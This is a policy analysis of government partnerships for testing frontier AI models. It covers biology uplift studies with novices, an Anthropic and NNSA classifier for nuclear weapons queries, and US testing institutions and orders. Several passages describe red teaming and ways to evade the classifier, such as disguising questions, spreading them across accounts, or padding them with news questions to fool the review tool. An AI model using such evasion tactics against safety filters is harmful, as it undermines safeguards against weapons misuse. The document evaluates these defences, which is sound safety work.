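While preparing for the study, the scientists tried a version of ChatGPT that could work with video and sound. It repeatedly gave novices instructions to press a red button on a piece of equipment that had no red button. This caused considerable confusion, according to *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), an assessment of the study by a researcher at the University of Virginia. An expert would have known to ignore these instructions, but a novice could waste hours looking for the button or do something unsafe.

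Some participants also complained that this version interrupted them with too many questions, and some disliked its voice. Participants also had trouble placing the camera to show their work properly. The scientists switched to o1 and encouraged participants to use Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that searches for sources and writes reports. This reduced the problems but removed the voice and video that had made the original plan new. The scientists still think these features will be essential to an AI assistant for unskilled people, so readers may learn little from the published comparison about the kind of system that worries the scientists most.

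The researchers suggest that their observations could lead to new safeguards. For example, a model could refuse to give specific instructions for operating common laboratory equipment. Such refusals might slow an attacker, but they would also hinder students and technicians, who ask for these instructions far more often.

### Observing people instead of testing for significance

The scientists argue that future studies should focus more on how AI changes what people do than on proving that uplift exists, because a yes-or-no result leaves out too much. They would record the number and type of mistakes at each step and have several observers watch each participant independently. They would give these observations as much weight as the success rates.

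They also propose choosing the number of participants based on how persistent the imagined attacker is. If the attacker has a 1% chance of giving up after a failure, the group with AI should have about 100 people, so that the study can detect a success that happens only once in 100 tries. This is a rough guide at best, because the number needed also depends on how often people succeed without AI.

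The argument for close observation is persuasive for a pilot, because nobody could have learned about the red button from the success rates. But a developer eventually has to make a yes-or-no decision about whether a model needs stronger safeguards, and for that it needs some idea of the size of the effect as well as a description of it. According to Último Segundo's *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (2026), Anthropic turned on stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific knowledge to develop weapons.

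### A trial with 153 novices

Active Site, a research non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran a much larger experiment between June and August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment, in which 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked on five tasks over eight weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to the internet and models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the other 76 to have only the internet. The developers' filters for dangerous questions were off.

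Three of the tasks represented the main steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence: keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Participants made a harmless virus that cannot reproduce by itself. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions, and had to work out which materials they needed. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

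Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring very small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Keeping human cells alive | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% |
| Producing the virus | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

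Only five people in the internet group and four in the AI group completed all three core tasks. The AI group did better at four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant among all participants. The clearest difference was in keeping cells alive, which people with AI also managed about six days earlier.

This trial had 15 times as many participants as the one at Los Alamos but still did not settle the question. Its organizers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Because so few people in either group succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of success. Hong and colleagues later pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range is 0.74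 to 2.62, so AI could also make success less likely.

The records of what people did were more informative, which supports the Los Alamos scientists' argument. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate than the other group on 21 of them. People who used AI more did not do better at keeping cells alive, and both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it was less helpful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

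But those detailed results were useful partly because the trial had a large, randomly chosen comparison group, which is needed to measure the size of an effect. At Los Alamos, an observer could see that ChatGPT's instructions confused a novice, which could help explain the results. With only five people using the internet alone, though, it would be hard to tell whether bad websites confused novices just as often.

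### What the transcripts changed

A later analysis of the participants' chats and notebooks suggests that the need for "tacit knowledge", the practical skill that people learn by doing, only partly explains Active Site's result. Many people had taken the result as evidence that biology depends on such knowledge. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports the analysis, which was done by SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, and the research institute RAND.

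They looked at the DNA task, in which participants first decide which pieces of DNA to join and how, a step they can do entirely on a computer. According to the original trial's records, 56 people in the AI group had requested the right pieces, but only 12 of them assembled the DNA correctly. It looked as if most had failed because they were clumsy in the laboratory.

The notebooks showed that many participants had requested wrong pieces along with the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people made a final attempt that could have worked. Of those, 12 succeeded, so the success rate for the hands-on part may have been as high as 41% instead of 21%. Some of the people who chose the wrong pieces might have failed later anyway, so the true rate could be lower.

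The mid-2025 models had often given bad advice on this decision. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models released in 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes and handle badly written questions better. They therefore expect a repeat of the trial to find more uplift, though nobody can be sure until someone runs it. This comparison is a good example of what the Los Alamos scientists wanted. Researchers can use a list of the mistakes behind a success rate to decide what to check in the next model, even though the rate itself goes out of date.

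The study also weakens the case for treating inexperience as a safeguard. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the simplest ways to misuse biology need only basic laboratory skills. The Los Alamos results give this some support, since two of the five novices made proinsulin with only the internet for help. That was a harmless classroom-style exercise, far easier than making a weapon. Still, uplift studies can distract from what novices can do without AI. Something many people can already do unaided may be dangerous even when the uplift from AI is small.

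### Larger gains on a computer

Studies that keep participants at a desk have found much more uplift. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of difficult biology problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. On three of the four sets with expert scores, novices with AI also beat the experts, who had the internet but no AI.

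The main difference from Active Site's study was the work participants did. A novice can copy an answer into a form without understanding it, but in a laboratory they have to turn the answer into a series of physical actions and notice when something goes wrong. Participants in both studies used models of about the same generation, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so newer models do not explain the difference in results.

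The computer-based study has its own weaknesses. Only ten people did the written and multiple-choice problems, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47 did the longer programming tasks. Participants knew when they had AI, which may have affected how hard they tried, and a few found some of the questions online. On the other hand, in one long virology task everyone received the key scientific paper, which probably made AI's advantage look smaller.

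The models often did better alone than the novices did with the models' help, which is perhaps the study's most useful result for safety testing. A developer that tests only the model may therefore overestimate what an untrained person can do with it today. That gap could close as people get better at using AI, even if the model doesn't change.

Anthropic's experiments show a similar contrast between practical work and planning. In 2024, the company found no evidence that Claude helped people with basic biology procedures. In a later test, participants had up to two days to write a hypothetical plan for acquiring biological weapons, and those with Claude Opus 4 scored higher and made fewer important mistakes than those with only the internet. The two tests used different models, so comparing them is less reliable than comparing Active Site's trial with the computer-based study.

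### Whether the partnership worked

The best thing about the partnership is that Los Alamos paid for the study and published it under its own scientists' names. OpenAI's employees gave technical help but were not authors. The paper describes an embarrassing fault in OpenAI's product, which a report controlled by the company might have left out, and reports that the main result is inconclusive.

The study was still an easy test of the laboratory's independence, because it found nothing that would have forced OpenAI to delay or restrict a model, so the company had little reason to object. Publication would have been much harder if all five people with ChatGPT had succeeded at something dangerous and all five without it had failed.

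Active Site had closer financial ties to industry. Its outside funders, who paid for a far larger trial than Los Alamos ran, included the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies. Hong and colleagues state that the funders had no authority over the design, but the forum and another funder, Sentinel Bio, each had a representative on the advisory board that authorized publication.

The partnership's greatest weakness was that it was slow. The results came out a year after OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, when the company had already released GPT-5, so they were too late to help anyone decide whether o1 was safe to release. Los Alamos also made little use of what only a developer can offer. It tried an interface less polished than OpenAI's public products, but then switched to a model that ordinary customers could use.

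Some delay is unavoidable, since the scientists say that designing the procedures, getting ethical approval, running the experiment and interpreting the results could take weeks to months. Active Site was faster, publishing its results six months after its trial ended, but OpenAI released GPT-5 while that trial was under way. Such a study is unlikely to keep up with new models unless the laboratory has its staff, procedures and approvals ready before a model arrives.

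Large numbers of people can be recruited for a test before a model's release. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a study of an unreleased model's usefulness for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The organizers invited more than 7,000 people and ended up with 527 usable teams of non-experts.

As a compromise, the Los Alamos scientists propose running one or more large experiments, perhaps through a consortium, to find out where AI helps or misleads people. Researchers would then turn those moments into a quick test, using text, images and sound, that they could give to every new model. This would be much cheaper than running a laboratory study with novices for each release. But the quick test would become less accurate as people learned to use AI better, so researchers would still have to repeat the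 human experiment regularly. Once a year might be enough if the quick test covered the releases in between.

### No repeat with a newer model

There is no public sign that Los Alamos and OpenAI have repeated their study. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025), published in the same month as the paper, described the Los Alamos work without giving its results. OpenAI's *Advancing the next era of national science* (2026), published in July, did the same. In it, OpenAI promised some laboratory leaders early access to new models, partly so they could prepare evaluations, but did not announce another study of novices.

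OpenAI has continued to test its models on biology in other ways. In December 2025, Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* reported on the company's work with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up. According to OpenAI's *Accelerating biological research in the wet lab*, GPT-5 improved a procedure for copying DNA over several rounds of real experiments. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a set of 100 tasks that test how well AI interprets raw laboratory data. Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes a test in which a newer model had to carry out laboratory work in a simulation.

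These tests measure a model's abilities rather than what an untrained person can do with its help. They are quicker to run, and they will matter more if automated laboratories replace manual work. But they would not have shown that a novice was searching for a button that did not exist.

Funding may determine who runs the next large study. Los Alamos paid for its ten-person pilot itself. Britain has since set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. The British lab could support regular trials with hundreds of people, but if the companies provide most of the money, it will need commitments that they cannot withdraw after a bad result.

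## The Anthropic classifier for nuclear weapons queries

Los Alamos could study biological risk with harmless bacteria and publish its methods, but nuclear weapons are harder to study openly because much of what a tester needs to know is classified. In April 2024, NNSA, DOE's nuclear weapons agency, began testing whether Anthropic's Claude models would reveal dangerous nuclear information. OpenAI and Los Alamos announced their study three months later. By August 2025, the NNSA tests had led to a classifier, an automatic filter that looks for conversations about building nuclear weapons. Six months later, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology.

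### Why Anthropic could not test alone

Without access to weapons designs, Anthropic's staff could not reliably tell a dangerous answer from one found in textbooks. Anthropic wrote that the risk is hard for a private company to assess alone because this information is so sensitive.

Anthropic could have made Claude refuse every nuclear question, but that would have shut out engineering students, doctors who use radioactive isotopes and anyone curious about energy policy. Their questions use the same terms as weapons work, so Anthropic had to know how to tell dangerous questions from harmless ones.

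NNSA knew that but could not simply tell Anthropic, because some of the explanation was classified. Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations with a government agency. The company found it harder to work around these two restrictions than to build the classifier.

### From red teaming to a filter

NNSA's experts first red teamed Claude 3 Sonnet, trying to make it produce harmful answers. They later red teamed Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). They worked in a top secret environment, and Anthropic believed that nobody had used a frontier model in one before. The company did not disclose the findings but planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organizations that could run their own tests.

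After a year of red teaming, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of risk indicators, which are signs that a conversation is about developing a weapon rather than energy, medicine or policy. NNSA prepared the list at a classification level Anthropic's staff could access. The company's announcement includes no examples of the indicators.

Anthropic's staff turned the list into a classifier that labels conversations as they happen, much as a spam filter labels email. To test it on conversations whose correct labels they knew, they took example prompts from NNSA and generated hundreds more, some concerning and some harmless. They ran these through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, whose staff checked the labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier, and the two sides repeated the process.

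Invented prompts let NNSA check the filter without seeing any user's data, and let Anthropic build it without learning weapons secrets. But a list of warning signs written for sharing presumably leaves out any that are classified, so the filter may be weakest on the most sensitive subjects.

Anthropic credits NNSA and "DOE national laboratories" but does not name the laboratories in its announcement. It also does not specify the type of agreement or say who paid. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the terms resembled those of a CRADA, or whether NNSA could have published a critical report.

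### What the test results mean

In the test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons queries and flagged none of the harmless prompts. It labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reported that the test used more than 300 prompts.

Anthropic did not say how many of the prompts were harmful, but the classifier's error rates give an estimate. It missed 5.2% of harmful prompts and made no mistakes on harmless ones, and its mistakes came to 3.8% of all prompts. The harmful share was therefore 3.8 divided by 5.2, or about 73%. In a set of 300, that would mean 219 harmful prompts, of which the classifier missed about 11, and 81 harmless ones.

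The classifier labelled all 81 harmless prompts correctly, but that is too small a sample to show that false alarms are rare. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3.7% of harmless conversations would still have about a 5% chance of getting all 81 right (0.963^81 ≈ 0.05), so by the usual statistical standard, the true false-positive rate could be anywhere from zero to about 3.7%. A similar calculation for the 219 harmful prompts puts the true detection rate between about 91% and 97%.

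Both ranges assume that the test prompts resemble those of real users. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that Anthropic used synthetic prompts both to train and to test the classifier. If all the prompts came from the same source, the classifier may have learned their style along with their subject. Anthropic did not say whether the published figures came from prompts that were new to the final version. Someone who wanted to build a weapon might disguise the questions or spread them over several accounts.

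The 96.2% figure is the least useful of the three because it depends on the share of test prompts that are harmful. Almost three-quarters of the test prompts were harmful, whereas hardly any real conversations are. A filter that labelled every real conversation harmless would be right well over 99% of the time while missing every harmful one.

### Why a small error rate matters

A filter's false alarms can easily outnumber the real attempts at misuse it catches. In a hypothetical example, Claude's users have one million conversations about nuclear subjects, 100 of which are real attempts to get help with a weapon. The filter catches 95 of those attempts. The number of harmless conversations it also flags depends on its false-positive rate.

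| False-positive rate | False alarms | Real attempts among flagged conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | About 37,000 | 1 in 390 |
| 0.1% | About 1,000 | 1 in 12 |
| 0.01% | About 100 | About 1 in 2 |

Anthropic's test results are consistent with every row of this table. At the highest rate in the table, an employee would have to read 390 flagged conversations to find one that was harmful. If Claude instead refused to answer whenever the classifier flagged a conversation, it would refuse in about 37,000 harmless conversations.

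To show that the classifier's false-positive rate was below 0.01%, Anthropic would need to test about 30,000 harmless prompts without a false positive. NNSA's staff could hardly check that many by hand. But real traffic includes many harmless conversations, and Anthropic only has to examine the ones the classifier flags.

Real traffic is much less helpful for finding weapons queries that the classifier misses, because nobody will notice a well-disguised query unless someone reviews the conversations it lets through. For these, Anthropic still needs test prompts from people who know what a serious attempt would look like.

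### The filter on real conversations

When Anthropic announced the classifier, the company was already running it experimentally on a portion of Claude's traffic. Anthropic said the classifier worked well on that traffic but published no detection or false-alarm rates for it.

Anthropic reported that when events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about those events. The company corrected these errors with a second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations and reviews them together. A question about enriching uranium may look suspicious on its own, but less so next to questions about a ceasefire and the price of oil.

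Using a second tool to examine only the conversations that the first one flags is a sensible way to reduce false alarms. But the second tool can also wrongly clear someone. For example, a person who knew about the review could surround a dangerous question with questions about the news. Anthropic did not report how often the second tool cleared conversations it should have flagged.

The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's own red teamers, who were sending Claude harmful prompts without knowing that the classifier was on. This is better evidence than the synthetic test in one respect, because the red teamers had not written their prompts to test the classifier. However, Anthropic did not report how many prompts got through. NNSA could repeat this unplanned test regularly by having its experts send disguised questions through ordinary accounts and then telling Anthropic how many the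 classifier missed.

### What outsiders cannot judge

The published figures show how well the classifier sorts prompts, but not whether Claude could have helped anyone build a weapon, because the red-teaming results remain secret. If Claude gave NNSA's experts useful help, the classifier addressed a serious risk, and the 5.2% of queries it missed are worrying. If Claude gave them only information they could have found in a good library, the classifier is mainly a precaution against later models.

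The filter may still be a worthwhile precaution, because it costs Anthropic little compared with the harm it might prevent, and it is better to build it before a model becomes dangerous than afterwards. But anyone building a nuclear weapon also needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which a chatbot cannot supply. The materials for biological weapons are easier to get, and the public has no way to tell whether the same effort would be more valuable there.

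Los Alamos was able to report that ChatGPT had told novices to press a button that did not exist, but NNSA cannot publish a similar error about nuclear weapons if the details would help a weapons programme. It could still publish how many serious failures it found in each model and whether newer models did better or worse. Congress's auditors could check those numbers if they had the necessary clearances.

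### Sharing the method with other developers

Anthropic planned to share its approach with competitors through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, and said that other developers could build similar safeguards with NNSA. A company spokesperson told FedScoop that others could easily implement the tool.

The genome project practised this kind of sharing, which a CRADA's secrecy terms can prevent. Sharing also makes commercial sense, because Anthropic would gain little by keeping the filter to itself and a nuclear incident involving any chatbot would probably hurt the whole industry.

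It is unclear whether another developer has adopted the method. A competitor would need more than a description of it, because NNSA supplied the indicators and the experts who checked the labels. NNSA would need enough staff to help several companies at once. A single set of test prompts, held by NNSA or a weapons laboratory, would reduce that work and let the government compare the companies' filters. This kind of filter cannot protect a model whose weights are public, because users can run the model without the filter.

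### The order of February 2026

A dispute over the Pentagon's use of Claude, unrelated to the classifier, interrupted Anthropic's federal work. In 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. According to Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the company agreed, except that it would not allow Claude to be used for lethal autonomous warfare without human oversight or for mass surveillance of Americans.

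*Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the argument came to a head over whether the military could use Claude to shoot down a missile heading for the United States in a hypothetical nuclear attack.

The Pentagon gave Anthropic until 5:01 p.m. on February 27, 2026, to accept its terms. Shortly before the deadline, Trump directed every federal agency to stop using the company's technology immediately. PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* reported that the Pentagon got six months to phase it out because the military had already built Claude into some of its platforms. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk" and told military contractors to stop doing business with it.

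The order had broad effects at the national laboratories. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory expands Claude for Enterprise* had announced access for about 10,000 people at that laboratory, including scientists working on nuclear deterrence. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) listed Lawrence Berkeley as another user. In early March, Buntz's *Can your lab still use Claude?* (2026) reported that federally funded laboratories did not know whether they could keep using Claude without risking their government work.

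An NNSA spokesperson told Salem that DOE was reviewing "all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology". The outcome of that review is unclear, as is whether NNSA stopped testing Claude. The order did not require Anthropic to switch off the classifier, which runs on the company's own systems. But NNSA's experts have to use a model to test it, so an order to cease "all use" would, as worded, stop the testing. Without those experts, Anthropic could keep running the classifier but would find it harder to learn whether it still worked on newer models.

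NNSA was testing a product that the government was also buying. Axios described the partnership as partly an effort to find safe ways to deploy Claude in top secret environments. Anthropic gained both a potential customer and a knowledgeable tester. Combining these roles became a disadvantage when a dispute over one department's purchase threatened another department's safety work.

### The two court rulings

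Anthropic sued on March 9 and named DOE and Energy Secretary Chris Wright among the defendants. The company argued that the government was punishing it for its views on AI safety and that Congress had never authorised a ban across all agencies. It cited its classified work with DOE as evidence that officials had trusted it until its dispute with the Pentagon.

On August 27, a federal court in California ruled for Anthropic. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court found that the Pentagon's designation was invalid under the procurement law it relied on and was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the court issued a permanent injunction that also covers related enforcement by other agencies.

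The Pentagon had also designated Anthropic under a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation by two votes to one. The majority did not need to find that Anthropic meant any harm, because the second law covers the risk that "any person" might interfere with a system, whereas the law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary". The majority also concluded that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's public advocacy.

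The evidence included Claude's refusals to answer researchers' questions at one agency, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Steptoe's account does not connect those refusals with the nuclear classifier, and Anthropic later resolved the problems. Still, many safety filters are meant to refuse some questions. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* suggests that the government could use the same law against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its needs. A developer might therefore hesitate to add a safeguard that one department wants if another may hold it against the company.

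The surviving designation applies to Pentagon contracts, so it does not by itself stop NNSA from working with Anthropic. It could still affect a DOE laboratory that uses Claude in research for the Pentagon. According to Mondaq, contractors have to remove Anthropic's products only if a Pentagon contracting officer tells them to in writing. By November 13, Anthropic had challenged the appeals court's decision.

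### Relations since the break

Anthropic's relations with the rest of the government have improved unevenly. The White House led efforts to repair them after the Pentagon dispute, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Then in June 2026, the government imposed export controls on two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had to block foreign nationals from using Fable 5, which in practice meant taking it offline for everyone.

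The government seemed concerned about a "jailbreak", a trick that gets past a model's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow and that people could find the same software flaws with other companies' models. The government lifted the controls after more than two weeks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his team had "worked closely with Anthropic" to analyse and approve Fable 5 (CBS News, *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions*).

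DOE's relationship with Anthropic also seems to have survived. Anthropic's *Genesis Mission partnership* presents the nuclear classifier and the Livermore deployment as the basis for further work with the department, and in October 2026 Anthropic was among the contributors to DOE's Genesis Mission. But neither fact shows that NNSA has resumed its red teaming. Anthropic has released several generations of more capable models since the experts started with Claude 3 Sonnet, so a list of indicators based on the early models may be out of date.

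DOE could protect this work from the next political dispute by keeping the safety testing agreement separate from any purchase of the model. The agreement could let NNSA keep a tested version and continue its research if the government stopped buying from the company. A president could still order the testing to stop, so any future ban would also need a written exemption for it. The government has more reason to test a supplier's model after losing trust in the supplier, especially when millions of people still use the model.

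## Government testing of frontier models and the laboratories' part in it

NNSA's red teaming of Claude and the Los Alamos study with OpenAI were separate arrangements, each between one company and one part of DOE. In 2024 the Biden administration tried to organise such testing across the government. Under its plan, the Commerce Department would deal with the AI companies, while DOE and its laboratories would test for nuclear risks and do most of the classified work. Commerce's testing office has since changed its name twice and stopped publishing its results. The Trump administration's main order on model testing, signed in June 2026, does not mention DOE.

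### The 2024 plan

In an executive order on AI signed on October 30, 2023, President Biden directed the Commerce Department to work with DOE on testbeds, which are computers and other facilities set aside for testing AI. He also directed DOE to fund a research network on privacy-enhancing technologies, which let people use data without revealing whom it describes. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

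By then Commerce had founded the US AI Safety Institute within NIST. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to their major new models before and after release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or cover every frontier developer.

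The same month, Commerce signed a *Memorandum of Understanding* with the Department of Energy. The text, published by the department, assigns the tests as follows:

| Subject | Unclassified tests | Classified tests |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and radiological threats | DOE leads | DOE leads |
| Chemical and biological threats | Commerce leads; DOE also runs tests | DOE runs tests |
| Cyberattacks, autonomy and loss of control | Commerce leads | Not assigned |

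Commerce also leads negotiations with AI companies for access to their models, on behalf of both departments, so a company doesn't have to bargain with several laboratories at once. But a laboratory that needs a model without its safeguards has to rely on Commerce to ask for it. The memorandum leaves both departments free to work with anyone else, so a laboratory can still sign its own agreement with a developer.

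The rules on sharing findings are loose. DOE can brief Commerce staff who have clearances and a need to know on classified results. The departments also intend to exchange red-teaming methods and results "as appropriate", and their lawyers must negotiate separate agreements to protect a company's secrets. The memorandum does not specify who should warn a developer about a serious fault, or how soon.

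In a memorandum of understanding with the Commerce Department, the Department of Energy (DOE) promised its best effort to give Commerce time on DOE's supercomputers and classified cloud systems. But the memorandum is not legally binding and commits no money, and either department can leave with 30 days' notice. The departments intended to announce it within 30 days of signing but took more than two months. *DOE and Commerce Department Sign Memorandum of Understanding* (Department of Energy, 2024) says the agreement lets the laboratories lend their expertise to the AI Safety Institute, whereas the Commerce Department described the institute as helping the laboratories.

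The memorandum runs until August 2029. Trump's revocation of the executive order did not end it, because it is based on older laws, but it is unclear whether the departments still follow it.

In November 2024 the AI Safety Institute also set up and chaired a taskforce called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) to coordinate research and tests across agencies. Its members came from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and NIH, and ten DOE laboratories took part. The taskforce gave the laboratories their first regular place in federal testing, but it could not make companies hand over models. Its current status is unclear.

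### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. In September 2026 Trump began calling AI "super intelligence", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. By late October CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

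The centre's leadership has changed repeatedly. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days in the job. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that people attributed his removal partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and NIST's head has been acting director since.

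The centre's public work stopped in June. Officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the new executive order, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times based on unnamed sources. The White House had also told CAISI to take down a May announcement that it would work with Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's AI company. CAISI continued to test models internally.

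A White House spokeswoman replied that many agencies were contributing to Trump's AI agenda and that Cairncross was protecting Americans while promoting innovation. Her reply does not explain why the reports had to stop. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed report on which model is best at breaking into computers would help criminals, but CAISI could have published summaries without those details. The order's deadline for the new testing framework was August 1, and CAISI had still not resumed publishing in November.

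The centre is also short of money. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) says it receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Transformer also counts half of a two-year federal loan, which brings this year's total to about $15 million, and says the British institute has more than three times the staff. The $10 million would pay for ten studies like the hypothetical biology study described earlier, and nothing else.

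Transformer also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic, in their safety documents for recent models, credit the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. This is weak evidence that CAISI's tests were poor, since the companies decide what to include and CAISI could not publish its own account. The dispute over Anthropic's models in June is better evidence that CAISI had limited influence. CAISI seems to have tested one of the models days before the government forced that model offline, but the results apparently had little effect on the decision.

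On November 8 the Associated Press, citing two former officials who did not want to be named, reported that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could change or soften the centre's findings to please the industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, said the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that needs secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Others think closer ties to Trump could bring the centre more prominence and money. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISSI.

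The supporters have a point, because CAISI had little influence on its own. But an informal arrangement makes it hard to find out later who asked to change a finding. A national laboratory would have somewhat more protection, since federal rules require its contractor to work objectively and independently. It would still be exposed to political pressure, as the February order against Anthropic showed.

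### A chemistry test from Scale AI

CAISSI still works with companies. In February 2025 it signed a CRADA with Scale AI, which builds tests for AI models, and in October 2026 the company published the first result, a benchmark called DualChem on a subject the government chose. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes.

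Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the questions. The models were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached roughly 67%. More worryingly, they usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous. Scale's researchers expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

Scale has kept the questions private so that developers cannot train their models on them. This is the arrangement suggested earlier for a shared safety test, except that a private company built and ran the test. The CRADA suits this work better than it would suit a test of the partner's own product, because Scale has a strong incentive to make a good test. But the first benchmark took 20 months to produce and has the usual limits of a written test.

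### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. Most of the order is about protecting computer systems. One section sets up tests of new AI models, but only of their "advanced cyber capabilities".

The order directs agencies to develop classified tests and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic intelligence agency, decides which models qualify. A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose those partners together. All of this is voluntary,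 and the order says it does not authorise mandatory licensing of new models.

The order gives DOE and its laboratories no role. DOE could take part only under a general phrase about coordinating with other agencies "as appropriate". The Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security lead the work and consult Commerce through NIST. The order also leaves out nuclear, chemical and biological risks, where the laboratories have the most to offer.

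Thirty days may be enough for an automated cyber test, but it would be far too short for a study of novices like the one at Los Alamos.

The Congressional Research Service warns that major developers could decline to take part, that the definition of a covered model could be too narrow, and that the review could be too short to find the risks. It adds that collecting sensitive details about many models in federal systems could attract attackers. The order provides no new money.

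Outsiders cannot easily judge how the framework works in practice. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined to produce key documents about the framework, despite a September agreement with the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued for them.

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. She proposes that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research and development centers as independent assessors, while government agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would also publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner, which the order does not give.

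DOE's contractor-run laboratories are such centers too, but Liu's four examples all work for the Pentagon. She argues that these four do not depend on AI developers for money, already know the agencies involved and have secure facilities, so the extra time and cost would be manageable. Their closeness to the Pentagon is also a drawback, because they would be checking the judgment of the NSA, which is part of their main customer. A DOE laboratory would be more independent of the NSA but less independent of the developers, because its scientists use their models.

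### The laboratories' role in the June 2026 memorandum

Three days after the executive order, Trump issued a national security memorandum that does give DOE some work. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires the energy secretary, the defence secretary and the heads of two intelligence bodies to form partnerships with willing AI companies within 120 days. The partnerships may include joint red-teaming exercises, help with vetting staff, and security research that companies cannot do alone.

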